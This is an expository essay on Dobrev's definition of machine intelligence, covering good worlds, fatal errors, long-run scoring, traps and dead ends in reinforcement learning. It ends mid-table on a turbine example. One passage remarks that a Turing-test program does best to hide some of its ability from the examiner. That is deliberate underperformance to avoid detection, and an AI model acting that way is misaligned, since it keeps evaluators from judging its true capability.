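# Good worlds and fatal errors: judging an agent over an endless life

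## What are a world, a life and a score?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, a *good world* is an environment that is not too complicated for a human being and in which a learner can recover from any mistake. Dimiter Dobrev, of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, gave the term this meaning in *A Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2004). His is one of a family of definitions that measure a program's intelligence by letting it act in many different worlds, each for a long time, perhaps forever, and scoring how well it does. This method works poorly when one early mistake, made before the program could have known better, determines everything that follows. Dobrev therefore excluded worlds in which that can happen.

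The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. An *agent* picks an action. The world changes in response and returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Then the agent picks again. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives a small example. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, so the reward is either a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one every time. If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, guessing two wins more on average, but the player can discover the bias only by playing.

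An agent's *policy* is the rule that picks its next action from everything that has happened so far. Current usage allows for chance. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a policy gives each possible action a probability, and a deterministic policy, which always picks one definite action, is a special case. Dobrev at first resisted the idea of a policy. He argued in *Comparison between the two definitions of AI* (2013) that an agent needs a memory of its own, because a person halfway to the fridge may have nothing in the record of past sights and actions to show whether the trip was for beer or for milk. A deterministic policy could work the decision out again from the same record, so the objection holds only if the agent chose partly at random. By *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Dobrev was defining AI as a strategy, which is the same thing as a policy.

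### Dobrev's world and its tree

Dobrev builds a world from four pieces. There is a set S of internal states, finite or infinite, and a state s₀ in S where everything starts. The function World(s, d) takes the current state s and the agent's action d and returns the next state. The function View(s) returns what the agent sees when the world is in state s. Running the world means applying the two functions over and over:

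s_{i+1} = World(s_i, d_i),  v_i = View(s_i).

A *life* is the resulting sequence of actions and observations. The states do not appear in it, because the agent never sees them directly.

Dobrev's own example, in *Giving the AI definition a form suitable for the engineer* (2013), is a game of tic-tac-toe in which the agent sees only one cell of the board at a time. The agent has six actions: it can move its "eye" in four directions, put a cross in the cell under the eye, or ask for a new game. A state of this world must record the contents of all nine cells, the position of the eye and, if a game has just ended, the result, because View depends only on the state. View returns only the contents of the cell under the eye (empty, cross or nought) and occasionally a score.

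The agent's possible futures form a tree, called the tree of obtainable states. From s₀ there is one branch for each action, leading to the state that action produces, and each of those states branches in the same way. With six actions, there are 36 nodes after two steps and more than 60 million after ten. Replacing the state at each node with what the agent would see there gives what Dobrev calls the tree of the life. Every life the agent could lead in this world is a path down this tree from the root.

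An agent cannot distinguish two worlds with the same tree of life, because the same actions lead to the same observations in both. Its policy depends only on past actions and observations, so it also behaves identically in both worlds and earns the same rewards. Suppose the tic-tac-toe world also contained a counter that advanced by one at every step but never affected View's output. The set of states would become infinite, but the tree would not change.

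Dobrev also points out that an agent that lives only once cannot go back to check whether the same action in the same state would have led to the same result. A fixed rule that is hard enough to discover looks random to the agent. For worlds with real randomness, the tree needs a second kind of branching, so the tree in *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition* (Dobrev, 2022) alternates between nodes where the agent chooses and nodes where the world responds.

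He wanted to keep the states, though. In 2013 he complained that Legg and Hutter had kept only the tree, which he compared to studying the graphs of functions and ignoring the functions. In his view, a world has a structure, and the agent's job is to work it out. That is a fair point about how an agent might learn, but it doesn't affect the score, which depends only on the life.

### Coping no worse than a human

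Dobrev's definition of AI first appeared in *PC Magazine Bulgaria* in November 2000. The mathematical version is dated 19 January 2004 and was published in the journal *Mathematica Balkanica* in 2005. Dobrev defines AI as a program which "in an arbitrary world will cope not worse than a human". The definition does not require knowledge, so a newborn baby qualifies as an intellect. Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, requires an intellect that is already educated.

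Dobrev acknowledges that an "arbitrary" world cannot mean every possible world. If World(s, d) ignores the action d, everybody copes equally well whatever they do. For any program, there is also some world too complicated for it. And a world may contain *fatal errors*, roughly, actions that permanently lower the best result the agent can still achieve, which would leave it without enough time to learn. He therefore restricts the definition to good worlds, which contain no fatal errors and are simple enough for a person to cope with. In 2004 he does not say exactly what makes an error fatal.

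In 2013 Dobrev accused Legg and Hutter of building on his definition without citing it. He later apologized, because a careful reading of an earlier paper of Hutter's showed him that Hutter had published the main concepts well before he did. There he also credits José Hernández-Orallo and a co-author with the first such definition, in 1998. Legg and Hutter's version is better known, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still presents their formula, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Dobrev's papers are useful for a narrower reason, which is that he wrote the exclusion of fatal errors into the definition itself and kept revising his view of it over nearly two decades.

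### Scoring a life that never ends

To say that a program copes no worse than a human, we need a way to compare two lives. In 2004 Dobrev compared only finite lives, scoring each by the number of good things the agent saw minus the number of bad. This doesn't work for endless lives, because an agent that wins 60% of its games and one that wins 90% would both score plus infinity.

Dobrev (2005), in *Formal Definition of AI*, therefore moved from a difference to a share. Life is now an endless series of games, each ending in a victory, a loss or a draw, and the *success* of any finite beginning of it is

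Success = (2 · N_victory + N_draw) / (2 · N_games).

This is just the average reward per game if a victory is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so it always lies between 0 and 1. For the whole life, compute the success of the first game, of the first two games, of the first three, and so on, and take the limit of that sequence. The same recipe works for rewards that arrive at every step: add up the first n rewards, divide by n, and let n grow. (Dobrev's 2022 paper does this with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, which stretches the scale to run from −1 to 1.)

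Sometimes there is no limit. Dobrev describes a world in which the agent gets one victory, then two losses, then four victories, then eight losses, with each block twice as long as the one before. The average at the end of each block goes like this:

| Games played | Victories so far | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
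| 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 127 | 85 | 0.669 |

The swings never die out, because each new block is longer than all the earlier ones together. After k pairs of blocks, the agent has played 4^k − 1 games and won (4^k − 1)/3 of them, so its average at the end of a losing block is exactly 1/3. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) derives this value for the same sequence. The next block adds 4^k victories, bringing the total to (4^{k+1} − 1)/3 in 2·4^k − 1 games, and this ratio falls towards 2/3 as k grows. The lower value, 1/3, is the *limit inferior* of the average, the lowest level it never stops returning to. The upper value, 2/3, is the *limit superior*. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) also uses this sequence as an example in which the long-run average does not exist.

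Dobrev's rule is to take the midpoint:

Success = ½ · (limit inferior + limit superior),

which gives this life a score of ½. The midpoint is a convention, and he has tried another. In the paper for engineers he lets such a life keep the whole interval from 1/3 to 2/3 as its value, and calls one life better than another only if its value lies wholly to the right. A life that settled down at 0.6 would then be neither better nor worse than the swinging one. Under the midpoint rule it is better.

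Even sensible worlds don't always produce a limit, because the agent's policy can cause the swings. In *Beyond discounted returns*, the world has a single state and two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and the swings come entirely from a policy that switches between the actions in blocks that double in length. Dobrev also mentions a program that understands its world perfectly well but sometimes plays to win and sometimes to lose. He asserts, without proof, that worlds that swing by themselves are too few to affect an average over many worlds.

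Where the limit does exist, it is extremely forgiving. Take an agent that loses its first million games and wins every game after that. After n games, with n above a million, its average is

(n − 1,000,000) / n = 1 − 1,000,000 / n.

The average is 0.5 after two million games, 0.9 after ten million and 0.999 after a billion. Its limit is 1, the same score as for an agent that never lost. This is true for any finite number of early losses, because changing m results moves the average after n games by at most m/n, which goes to 0 as n grows. But the score recovers only if the agent can still win the later games, which is why fatal errors are a problem for this kind of score.

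This forgiveness complicates the comparison with humans, because a real person dies after finitely many steps and everything they achieved disappears from the average. Dobrev notes that almost any program, however stupid, would then do no worse. He therefore compares programs with an "abstract human being" who never gets ill, tired or bored. For the comparison to work, this being must also never die.

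### Four terms from reinforcement learning

Much of the mathematics about mistakes concerns *Markov decision processes*, or MDPs. In an MDP, the agent sees the current state of the world, and the odds of the next state and the reward depend only on that state and the agent's action. The world with one state and two actions is one of the smallest possible MDPs.

A world is *partially observable* if some of its state is hidden from the agent. Dobrev considered ruling out such worlds by requiring View to give a different result for every state, but rejected the requirement as too strong: "We do not see behind our back." In his tic-tac-toe world, many different boards could have an empty cell where the agent is looking, so the agent has to remember what it saw elsewhere.

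*Regret* is how much less reward an agent gets than an optimal agent that knew the world from the start. If every game was winnable, the agent with a million early losses has a regret of one million, but its regret per game tends to zero. It therefore meets Hutter's ideal for a learning agent, which is to do as well in the long run as such an optimal agent.

*Discounting* gives later rewards smaller weights, so that the sum of an endless series of rewards stays finite. Usually each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor γ, a number below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward fourteen steps away counts for a little under half of an immediate one, and Hutter estimates that an agent with this γ will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. If each game takes one step and discounted scores are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the agent that loses a million games and then wins forever scores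 practically 0 with the same γ. Dobrev objects to discounting because it gives the most weight to the part of life in which the agent has not yet learned anything.

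## Why would a definition of intelligence exclude worlds with fatal errors?

Dobrev leaves knowledge out of his definition because he wants to measure how well a program learns. Including knowledge, he argues, would be like defining a computer as a box that shows windows and buttons and comes with some nice games, which describes software installed later as well as the hardware. A program that starts with no knowledge can learn only by acting and observing the results, so it will do badly at first.

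We excuse people's early mistakes because they are still learning. Dobrev points to the first eighteen years of human life, when even a crime brings a milder punishment. A fair test of a program would also ignore a training period and grade only what comes after it. In 2004 he sketched a test that puts the program in some artificial worlds, gives it enough time to learn, and then requires, for example, nine victories for every loss over the next hundred steps. But one world may take ten steps to learn and another ten million, so any fixed training period will be too short for some worlds.

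Over an endless life, any finite number of early losses doesn't affect the long-run average, so each agent gets as much training as it needs and nobody has to decide when the training ends. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) has an example that illustrates this, although he uses it for a different purpose. An agent has N possible actions, of which one is always right and the others are always wrong. It has to try them one at a time, and for any order it picks, there is a world in which its first N − 1 attempts fail. With a million actions, the agent could fail 999,999 times in a row and its average would still climb to 1.

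But if one of those 999,999 failures had been irreversible, the agent might have come to understand its world perfectly but been unable to use what it knew. An endless life is supposed to guarantee enough time for learning. Dobrev excluded fatal errors because a single one removes that guarantee.

### Heaven or hell

The standard example needs only two worlds and two actions, a and b. The first action decides everything, and after it the agent receives the same reward forever:

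| First action | Reward in world 1 | Reward in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| b | 0 forever | 1 forever |

Suppose an agent chooses action a with probability p. Its expected success is p in world 1 and 1 − p in world 2. These add up to 1, so the smaller is at most ½, and no policy can guarantee more than that. Tossing a fair coin guarantees an expected success of ½, but each life is equally likely to end in heaven, with a score of 1, or in hell, with a score of 0.

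The regret is just as bad. An agent that knew its world would collect m in the first m steps, so the expected regret is (1 − p)m in world 1 and pm in world 2. These add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more, however long the agent lives. In the world with a million actions, by contrast, the regret stops growing once the agent finds the right one.

Leike (2016) uses the same pair of worlds in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. He counts a class of problems as learnable only if some algorithm guarantees that regret grows more slowly than time. A policy that always starts with the same action has a regret of 0 in one of these worlds and m in the other, so he concludes that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable.

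A more intelligent agent has no better prospects here than a less intelligent one. The agent learns from its first reward which of the two worlds it is in, so by its second step it knows everything about its world, but it can't use that knowledge. Only an agent with prior knowledge of the world could do better, and Dobrev's definition is supposed to exclude prior knowledge.

Dobrev only asks a program to cope no worse than a human, who would also have to guess in these worlds, but this requirement causes a different problem. Let q be the probability that the human chooses a. To cope no worse in world 1, the program needs p ≥ q. To cope no worse in world 2, it needs 1 − p ≥ 1 − q, which is the same as p ≤ q. So p must equal q, which means the program has to choose a with exactly the same probability as the human.

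The same reasoning applies later in life. We can construct a world that leads to the earliest point at which the program and the human would act with different probabilities. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 forever for some action that the human is more likely to choose, and 0 forever for any other. The program does worse in this world, because the two behave identically up to that point and so reach it equally often. Some of these worlds would be excluded anyway because they are too complicated for a person, but the ones that depend on the first few actions are very simple. Dobrev wanted a program that learns as well as a person, but if he admitted these simple worlds, a program could pass only by copying human behaviour in every such situation, including bad guesses.

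### Where the example comes from

Hutter used the heaven and hell pair in April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, more than three years before Dobrev wrote the mathematical version of his definition. He wanted to know whether a single policy could do as well as any other policy in every world, apart from a difference that becomes negligible over a long life. Something like this is possible in pure prediction, where an agent guesses the next symbol of a sequence without influencing it. Hutter's universal predictor isn't given the source of the sequence, but it makes only finitely many errors whenever a predictor given the source would. A wrong guess loses one point, and the next symbol arrives regardless. Once actions can change the world, a mistake can affect everything that follows, and Hutter used heaven and hell to show that no policy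 can do well in both worlds. In 2007 he named the pair the "HeavenHell example".

Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, also identify traps as the difficulty in learning by acting. The agent doesn't know its world at first, so it can succeed in the long run only if its early mistakes do no lasting harm. Ryabko and Hutter set out to describe the environments that "forgive" such mistakes.

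The danger can last beyond the first step. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which the agent starts in a state where action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves it there. Action b moves it to a second state, where the reward is 0 forever. In another world the two actions are swapped, so every algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two worlds.

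In Kosoy's version, an agent can also fall in after a lucky first step. Many learning algorithms occasionally take a random action in case they have missed something better. Suppose an agent has settled on the safe action but, in 1% of its steps, picks one of the two actions at random with equal probability. It then has a 0.5% chance of falling in at each step. Its chance of surviving a thousand steps is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and if it never stops experimenting it is certain to fall in eventually. Kosoy notes that algorithms with guarantees for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Yet in the world with a million actions, an agent has to keep trying new things to succeed at all.

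Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Any untried action might lead to paradise, so the agent can't neglect it, but it might also lead to disaster, so the agent can't risk it. They say that nearly all of learning theory avoids this dilemma by assuming, explicitly or not, that every error is recoverable. Dobrev makes the assumption explicitly by excluding worlds with fatal errors.

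### A world that dislikes robots

To test his definition, Dobrev looked in 2013 for a world in which humans would do well and every program would do badly. If even one good world were like this, no program would satisfy the definition. He imagined a world that gives low scores to anyone it classifies as a robot and high scores to anyone it classifies as human.

Neither World nor View has any information about what the agent is made of, so the world can tell a robot from a human only by how the agent acts. A robot that acts like a human will therefore get the same scores as a human. If it gets low scores, it can infer that it has been recognised and keep changing its behaviour until they improve. This amounts to Turing's test, so Dobrev concludes that a program that meets his definition can also pass that test, though perhaps only after some training.

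But a world might recognize the robot at the very start, before it has learned to act like a human, and give it low scores from then on. Dobrev answers that such a world contains a fatal error, so the definition doesn't cover it.

We can see the difference by adding one bit to the state of the world. World sets the bit to 1 as soon as the agent does something no human would do, and the scores are low while it is 1. If World never resets the bit to 0, every path below that point in the tree of the life has low scores, even if the agent learns to act like a human. If World resets it after, say, a hundred steps of human-like behaviour, the agent can fail as many times as it needs to and its long-run average will still match a human's once it has learned to pass, so only the version with the reset can be a good world.

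The exclusion applies to the world, not to the robot. A person could also set the bit to 1 by acting mechanically for a moment, and would then be stuck with low scores too. People tend not to do this because they already know how to act like a human, so their advantage in the world without a reset is prior knowledge. Keeping that world in the definition would require the program to pass for human from its first step. Dobrev objects to Turing's test because it likewise demands an intellect that is already educated.

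His claim that the robot can learn to pass is a little hasty. The robot can tell from low scores that it has failed, but not what a human would have done. If there are no humans to watch, it has to find human behaviour by trial and error among an enormous number of alternatives. This may take an extremely long time, which can be ignored only because the robot's life is endless.

Dobrev doubts the converse, that a program able to pass the Turing test would also cope in an arbitrary world. Turing's examiner can catch a program for being too intelligent, so the program does best to hide some of its ability. Dobrev thinks the two definitions would be equivalent if the rules forbade the examiner to punish excessive intelligence.

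### Is exclusion the only way out?

The heaven and hell example proves that no agent can do well in every world, but not that we should exclude all worlds with fatal errors. World 1 is harmless by itself, since an agent that always chooses a does perfectly there. The problem is asking one agent to do well in both worlds. We could keep world 1 and drop world 2 if we had some reason to think that worlds like the first are more common or more natural. Dobrev's rule drops both because each contains a fatal error.

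The rule also excludes fatal errors that a good learner could foresee. Suppose a world has two buttons, one giving a reward of 1 and the other 0. A red light always marks the button that gives 0, which changes over time. For the first thousand steps, a mistake loses only that step's reward. At step 1,001, the agent's choice fixes its reward for every later step. An agent that has learned what the light means will secure a reward of 1 from then on, while one that has learned nothing will have to guess. This seems a reasonable test of learning, but Dobrev's rule excludes it.

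Dobrev could reply that in another possible world everything is the same for a thousand steps and then the light changes its meaning. The two worlds look identical until the choice becomes permanent, so they form another heaven-or-hell pair, and no agent can be sure of doing well in both. That is correct, and it holds for any warning we might build in. To prefer the first world, we have to assume that simpler worlds are more likely. Dobrev accepts this assumption when he appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that favours simpler explanations, to explain how he chose the test worlds for his 2005 definition.

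Another response is to keep the worlds and change the score. In 2007 Hutter suggested counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards. At each step, we compare the agent's action with what an agent that knew the world would do in the same situation. By this count, an agent in hell has made only one wrong decision, its first, because all actions in hell are equally good. Its share of wrong decisions after n steps is 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows. Hutter finds this fairer because we shouldn't blame somebody too much for a single wrong decision that they had too little information to get right.

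Plaut and colleagues reject this kind of scoring for high-stakes uses because it counts an agent that has gone to hell as a success. A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Hutter's proposal is more attractive for defining intelligence, because it stops one unlucky guess from deciding the whole score. But an agent that carelessly ignores the red light at step 1,001 and loses everything also has only one more wrong decision counted against it, the same as an agent that had no warning.

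Kosoy describes two usual ways around the problem. One is to assume that there are no traps, as Dobrev does. The other is to divide life into episodes and either return the agent to the starting state after each one or judge each episode only from wherever the earlier ones left the agent. Plaut and colleagues add two more, giving the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid disasters and letting it ask for help. These last two are sensible ways to build a safe machine, but they are hard to fit into a definition like Dobrev's because some of the knowledge comes from outside the agent.

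Dobrev himself tied the exclusion to endless life. In his 2005 definition, a life lasts 100 games of at most 1,000 steps each, and he no longer requires the worlds to be free of fatal errors. With so little time, he argues, an ordinary mistake can be as bad as a fatal one, because the agent may not live long enough to repair it. The exclusion protected a guarantee of unlimited training time, and a short life never offers that guarantee. (By 2018 Dobrev was saying that fatal errors "are not really a problem" at all, since they have little effect on an average over many lives.)

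Dobrev still insisted that some errors must be repairable. In one version of their definition, Legg and Hutter considered endless lives in which the rewards can never add up to more than 1. Dobrev objected that every error in such a world is fatal, because a missed reward is gone for good, and that people don't learn from their own fatal errors. But not every error in such a world is fatal. Suppose the agent gets a single reward of 1 the first time it gives the right answer and nothing after that. Its total is the same whether it finds the answer on its first attempt or its millionth, so its earlier mistakes lose it no reward.

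## What exactly is a fatal error?

Dobrev didn't say exactly what he meant by a fatal error until 2013, when he offered two definitions. In the first, Dobrev describes a fatal error as a group of internal states of the world that the agent can enter but never leave, and in which the rewards are relatively lower than outside. If the group has an exit, the agent can repair its mistake. If the group is no worse than the rest of the world, entering it wasn't a mistake. (Strictly speaking, the group of states is a trap, and the error is the action that leads into it.)

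The second definition uses the highest success the agent could still achieve in its life, rather than groups of states. We work out this number at every moment, assuming the agent acts as well as possible from then on. A fatal error is a step after which the number falls.

Acting "as well as possible" means acting like an agent that knows the world. A wrong first action in the heaven and hell example is therefore a fatal error, even though the agent isn't to blame for it.

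### A town and two islands

Suppose an agent lives in a town with two jobs. One gives a reward of 0.4 per step and the other gives 0.8. Switching jobs takes one step, during which the agent gets no reward. The agent can also take a boat to an east island or a west island, but neither boat brings anyone back. Each island has jobs too, and the agent can switch between jobs on the same island in the same way.

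| Place | Pay of each job | Mean pay | Best long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| East island | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| West island | 0, 0, 0, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Dobrev doesn't say how to compare the rewards inside a group of states with those outside. If we compare the mean pay, the west island is a trap and the east island isn't. The second definition gives the opposite answers. Taking the east boat lowers the best attainable average from 0.8 to 0.6. Taking the west boat leaves it at 0.8 because the agent needs only one good job.

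The second definition gives the sensible answers, since the mean in the first includes jobs that a competent agent would never take. We can fix the first by reading "lower rewards" as a lower best attainable success.

We should compare the group with the state the agent has just left, not with an earlier one. Suppose the east island has a room that locks behind anyone who enters, with a job inside that pays 0.6. An agent in this room can never leave, and it could once have earned 0.8 in the town. But it had already lost the town when it took the boat, so entering the room did not reduce what it could earn.

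### When the two definitions agree

With these two clarifications, the definitions agree in every deterministic world where success is the long-run average reward. Dobrev doesn't prove this, but the argument is short. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let B(s) be the best attainable success from state s.

If the agent can get from s to t in k steps, then B(s) is at least as high as B(t), because the agent can go to t and then do whatever is best from there. Those k steps don't affect its long-run average. So B can fall but never rise during the agent's life.

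Now suppose a step from s to s′ is a fatal error by the second definition, which means B(s′) < B(s). Consider the group of states that the agent can still reach from s′, including s′ itself. The agent can't leave this group, because it contains every state the agent can reach. It doesn't contain s, because if the agent could get back to s, B(s′) would be at least B(s). B is also no higher anywhere in the group than at s′. The agent has therefore entered a worse group of states that it can't leave, which is a fatal error by the first definition.

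The other direction follows directly. If a step from s leads into a group of states that the agent can't leave, and every state there has a lower best attainable success than s, then B falls at that step.

Ordinary mistakes leave B unchanged. Suppose the town has a ditch that takes 100 unpaid steps to climb out of. An agent with the better job loses 80 in pay by falling in, but B stays at 0.8 throughout.

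So a fatal error always makes it impossible to go back, but many harmless actions do too. In the tic-tac-toe world with a hidden counter that advances at every step, no state ever occurs twice, so every move takes the agent into a group of states it can't leave, without doing any harm. Some work on safe learning does focus on whether the agent can return. According to *First-Order Dead End Situations for Policy Guidance in Relational Problems*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define safety in terms of the probability of returning to the initial state. By that standard, the west boat is as unsafe as the east one.

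An error is fatal if it permanently lowers B, even from 0.8 to 0.799, so a fatal error need not be a catastrophe. Some irreversible losses aren't fatal because they leave B unchanged. Suppose the town holds a one-time festival that gives a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps. An agent that works through the festival for 0.8 per step is 200 behind for the rest of its life, but B is still 0.8.

### Avoiding fatal errors is not enough

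A fatal error makes the best outcome impossible to reach, but an agent can avoid fatal errors and still never reach it. For example, an agent that keeps the town's worse job forever makes no fatal error, because at every step it could still change jobs and bring its average up to 0.8. Its actual success is 0.4.

Dobrev recognised this problem in 2022, when he defined a best policy that never makes fatal errors. He illustrates it with a chess program that he wrote with his students. The program looked three moves ahead and chose any move that led to a win, whether the win was one move away or three. It therefore kept postponing checkmate, always three moves from victory. The problem disappeared when they made a quick win worth more than a slow one. Dobrev therefore judges policies first by the success of the whole life and uses early rewards to break ties.

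In some worlds, breaking ties doesn't help, because no best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a world in which the agent can collect a single reward by taking action 1. If it first does so at step t, the reward is 1 − 1/t. The agent should take the action eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

The same thing can happen with a long-run average. Suppose the agent earns nothing until it takes action 1, and if it first does so at step t, it earns 1 − 1/t at every later step. No strategy earns an average of 1, although some get as close to 1 as we like, so we have to define B as the lowest number that no strategy can exceed. B is 1 while the agent waits, but it falls to 0.9 if the agent acts at step 10 and to 0.999 if it acts at step 1,000. The agent makes a fatal error no matter when it acts,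 and if it never acts, it makes no fatal error but earns nothing.

A tolerance would remove this absurd result. If we ignored falls of 0.01 or less, the agent could safely act at any step from 100 onwards. But we would then have to choose the tolerance and decide how to treat a long series of losses that are each too small to count.

### Short and discounted lives

The two definitions agree only because a detour doesn't change the average over an endless life. In a life of 100 steps, an agent that wastes one step can earn an average of at most 0.792 instead of 0.8. The wasted step is a fatal error by the second definition but not by the first, because the agent can go straight back to work.

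Discounting has a similar effect. With γ = 0.95 and scores scaled from 0 to 1, wasting the first step lowers the best attainable score from 0.8 to 0.76. Falling into the ditch at the start lowers it to 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.005, which is almost as bad as hell.

We could instead measure success only from the present moment onwards. Under discounting, the value of the agent's future would then be very low at the bottom of the ditch but would return to 0.8 when it climbed out. On the east island it would stay at 0.6. This version can tell a temporary loss from a permanent one, but only if we look at what happens after the fall. (With a long-run average, it makes no difference whether we include the past.)

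### Error or bad luck?

In a deterministic world where the agent has finitely many actions, at least one of them always leaves B unchanged, so any fall in B results from the agent's choice of action. This isn't true when the world involves chance.

Suppose the agent is in a harbour where it can get 0.8 per step. A ferry has a 90% chance of reaching a port where the agent gets 1 per step forever, and a 10% chance of stranding it on a rock where it gets 0 forever. A raft has only a 50% chance of reaching the port and otherwise ends up on the same rock. The best plan is to take the ferry, with an expected success of 0.9. If the agent takes it and is unlucky, its best attainable success falls from 0.9 to 0. Under Dobrev's second definition, taken literally, this is a fatal error, even though the agent chose the best action available. If the agent takes the raft and is lucky, its best attainable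 success rises from 0.9 to 1, so this foolish choice doesn't count as an error.

We can separate the two by asking what an action was worth before chance decided the outcome. Let V(s) be the highest expected success from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the highest expected success once the agent has chosen action a in that state. If the agent then ends up in s′, its total loss is

V(s) − V(s′) = [V(s) − Q(s, a)] + [Q(s, a) − V(s′)].

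The first bracket is the error, which is never negative. The second is bad luck, which averages to zero over the possible outcomes. For the ferry that strands the agent, the error is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and the bad luck is 0.9. For the raft that arrives safely, the error is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the bad luck is −0.5.

Kosoy defines harmful actions in this way for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. She calculates V and Q with a discount factor γ, scales them to run from 0 to 1, and lets γ approach 1, so that the distant future counts for more and more. An action avoids traps if no other action has a higher Q in this limit. Of the ferry and the raft, only the ferry passes this test.

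The limit also separates fatal errors from ordinary ones. The loss from falling into the ditch is 0.8 × (1 − γ¹⁰⁰), which is about 0.79 when γ is 0.95 but only 0.008 when γ is 0.9999. The loss from taking the east boat is 0.2 however close γ is to 1. Kosoy gives a general bound on the loss from a nonfatal error, roughly 1 − γ times a number that measures how quickly the best attainable values change with γ. This number is larger in a world with deeper ditches.

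Kosoy informally describes a trap as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to time. The east island fits this description, since an agent there loses 0.2 per step compared with the better job in town, or 200,000 over a million steps. But in a world with infinitely many states, losses can grow forever without growing in proportion to time. Suppose an action makes the agent lose its pay of 0.8 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number. The agent loses 800 in the first million steps, but its long-run average is still 0.8. This action would not be fatal under either Kosoy's description or Dobrev's definitions.

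Whether a disaster counts as an error or as bad luck also depends on whether the world contains chance. Dobrev's worlds of 2004 are deterministic, so whether the ferry sinks must depend on something in the starting state, such as a hidden crack in the hull. An agent that knew about the crack would stay ashore, so boarding the ferry is a fatal error in that world. If the crack is instead a matter of chance, boarding the same ferry is only bad luck. An agent that lives once and can't see the hull can't tell the two cases apart.

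### Dead ends

A learner may make failure unavoidable long before it notices. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) study this problem for tasks that end, in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They call a final state *undesired* if it prevents the agent from achieving the maximum return. A *dead end* is a state from which every course of action leads to an undesired final state with probability 1, after a finite but possibly random number of steps.

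Fatemi and colleagues assume that the agent gets a signal when it enters an undesired final state but not when it enters a dead end. It can therefore keep choosing actions long after they can no longer prevent failure. When it fails, its last action may look like the mistake, although the real mistake happened much earlier. Dobrev makes a similar complaint about missed rewards in endless lives, where the agent may keep waiting forever for a reward it can no longer get.

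An example from intensive care is the medical dead end, which *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-Risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines as a condition in which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. To find such states, the paper sets up two separate learning problems. The first gives a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and the second gives +1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither uses discounting, so the best value in the first is minus the lowest achievable chance of death, and the best value in the second is the highest achievable chance of recovery. In a true dead end, these values are −1 and 0.

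A program has to estimate these values from data, so it flags a state when the estimates cross chosen thresholds. In an illustrative example, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues stop training early, and the program then misses some dead ends and flags a state that isn't one. They suggest that the most important states to flag may be those next to a dead end, where a doctor might have a last chance to act.

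A time limit makes dead ends easier to recognise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) assumes that an agent fails within H steps of entering one. If failure carries a penalty of 1 and each step of delay multiplies the penalty by γ, the lowest achievable penalty is 0 in a safe state and at least γ^(H−1) in a dead end. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, this gap is at least about 0.39. With H = 100, the guaranteed gap shrinks to about 0.00003, which could easily be mistaken for estimation error. An endless life has no such limit, so the signs of a fatal error can take arbitrarily long to appear.

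The concept of a dead end doesn't cover the east island, because life there never ends. The concept also requires failure to be certain, so a state from which even the best treatment has a 99% chance of failing isn't a dead end. By Kosoy's test, though, an action that led there from a healthy state would be a terrible error.

### Fatal transitions

For a machine that can break, a single bad moment may matter more than the long-run average. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) calls a transition from one state to the next *fatal* if its reward is below a chosen safety threshold. An action is fatal if it has any chance of causing such a transition. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal transition. A state is *critical* if the agent can still stay safe but has at least one action that is fatal or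 may lead to a supercritical state.

They test these ideas on a simplified gas turbine. More fuel produces more power, but it can also cause a humming in the combustion chamber that may damage the turbine. At each step, the agent can raise or lower the fuel level by 0.05 or leave it alone. The new humming and the reward are then

humming = max(2 · fuel · old humming, fuel / 5),

reward = 4 · fuel² − ((humming − fuel / 5) / 5)²,

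where fuel means the new fuel level. The safety threshold is −1. Suppose the turbine is running at a fuel level of 0.95 with a humming of 1, and the agent starts to reduce the fuel as quickly as it can:

| Steps after the agent reacts | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3.58 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 3.06 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 4.90 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 7.34 | 0.18 |
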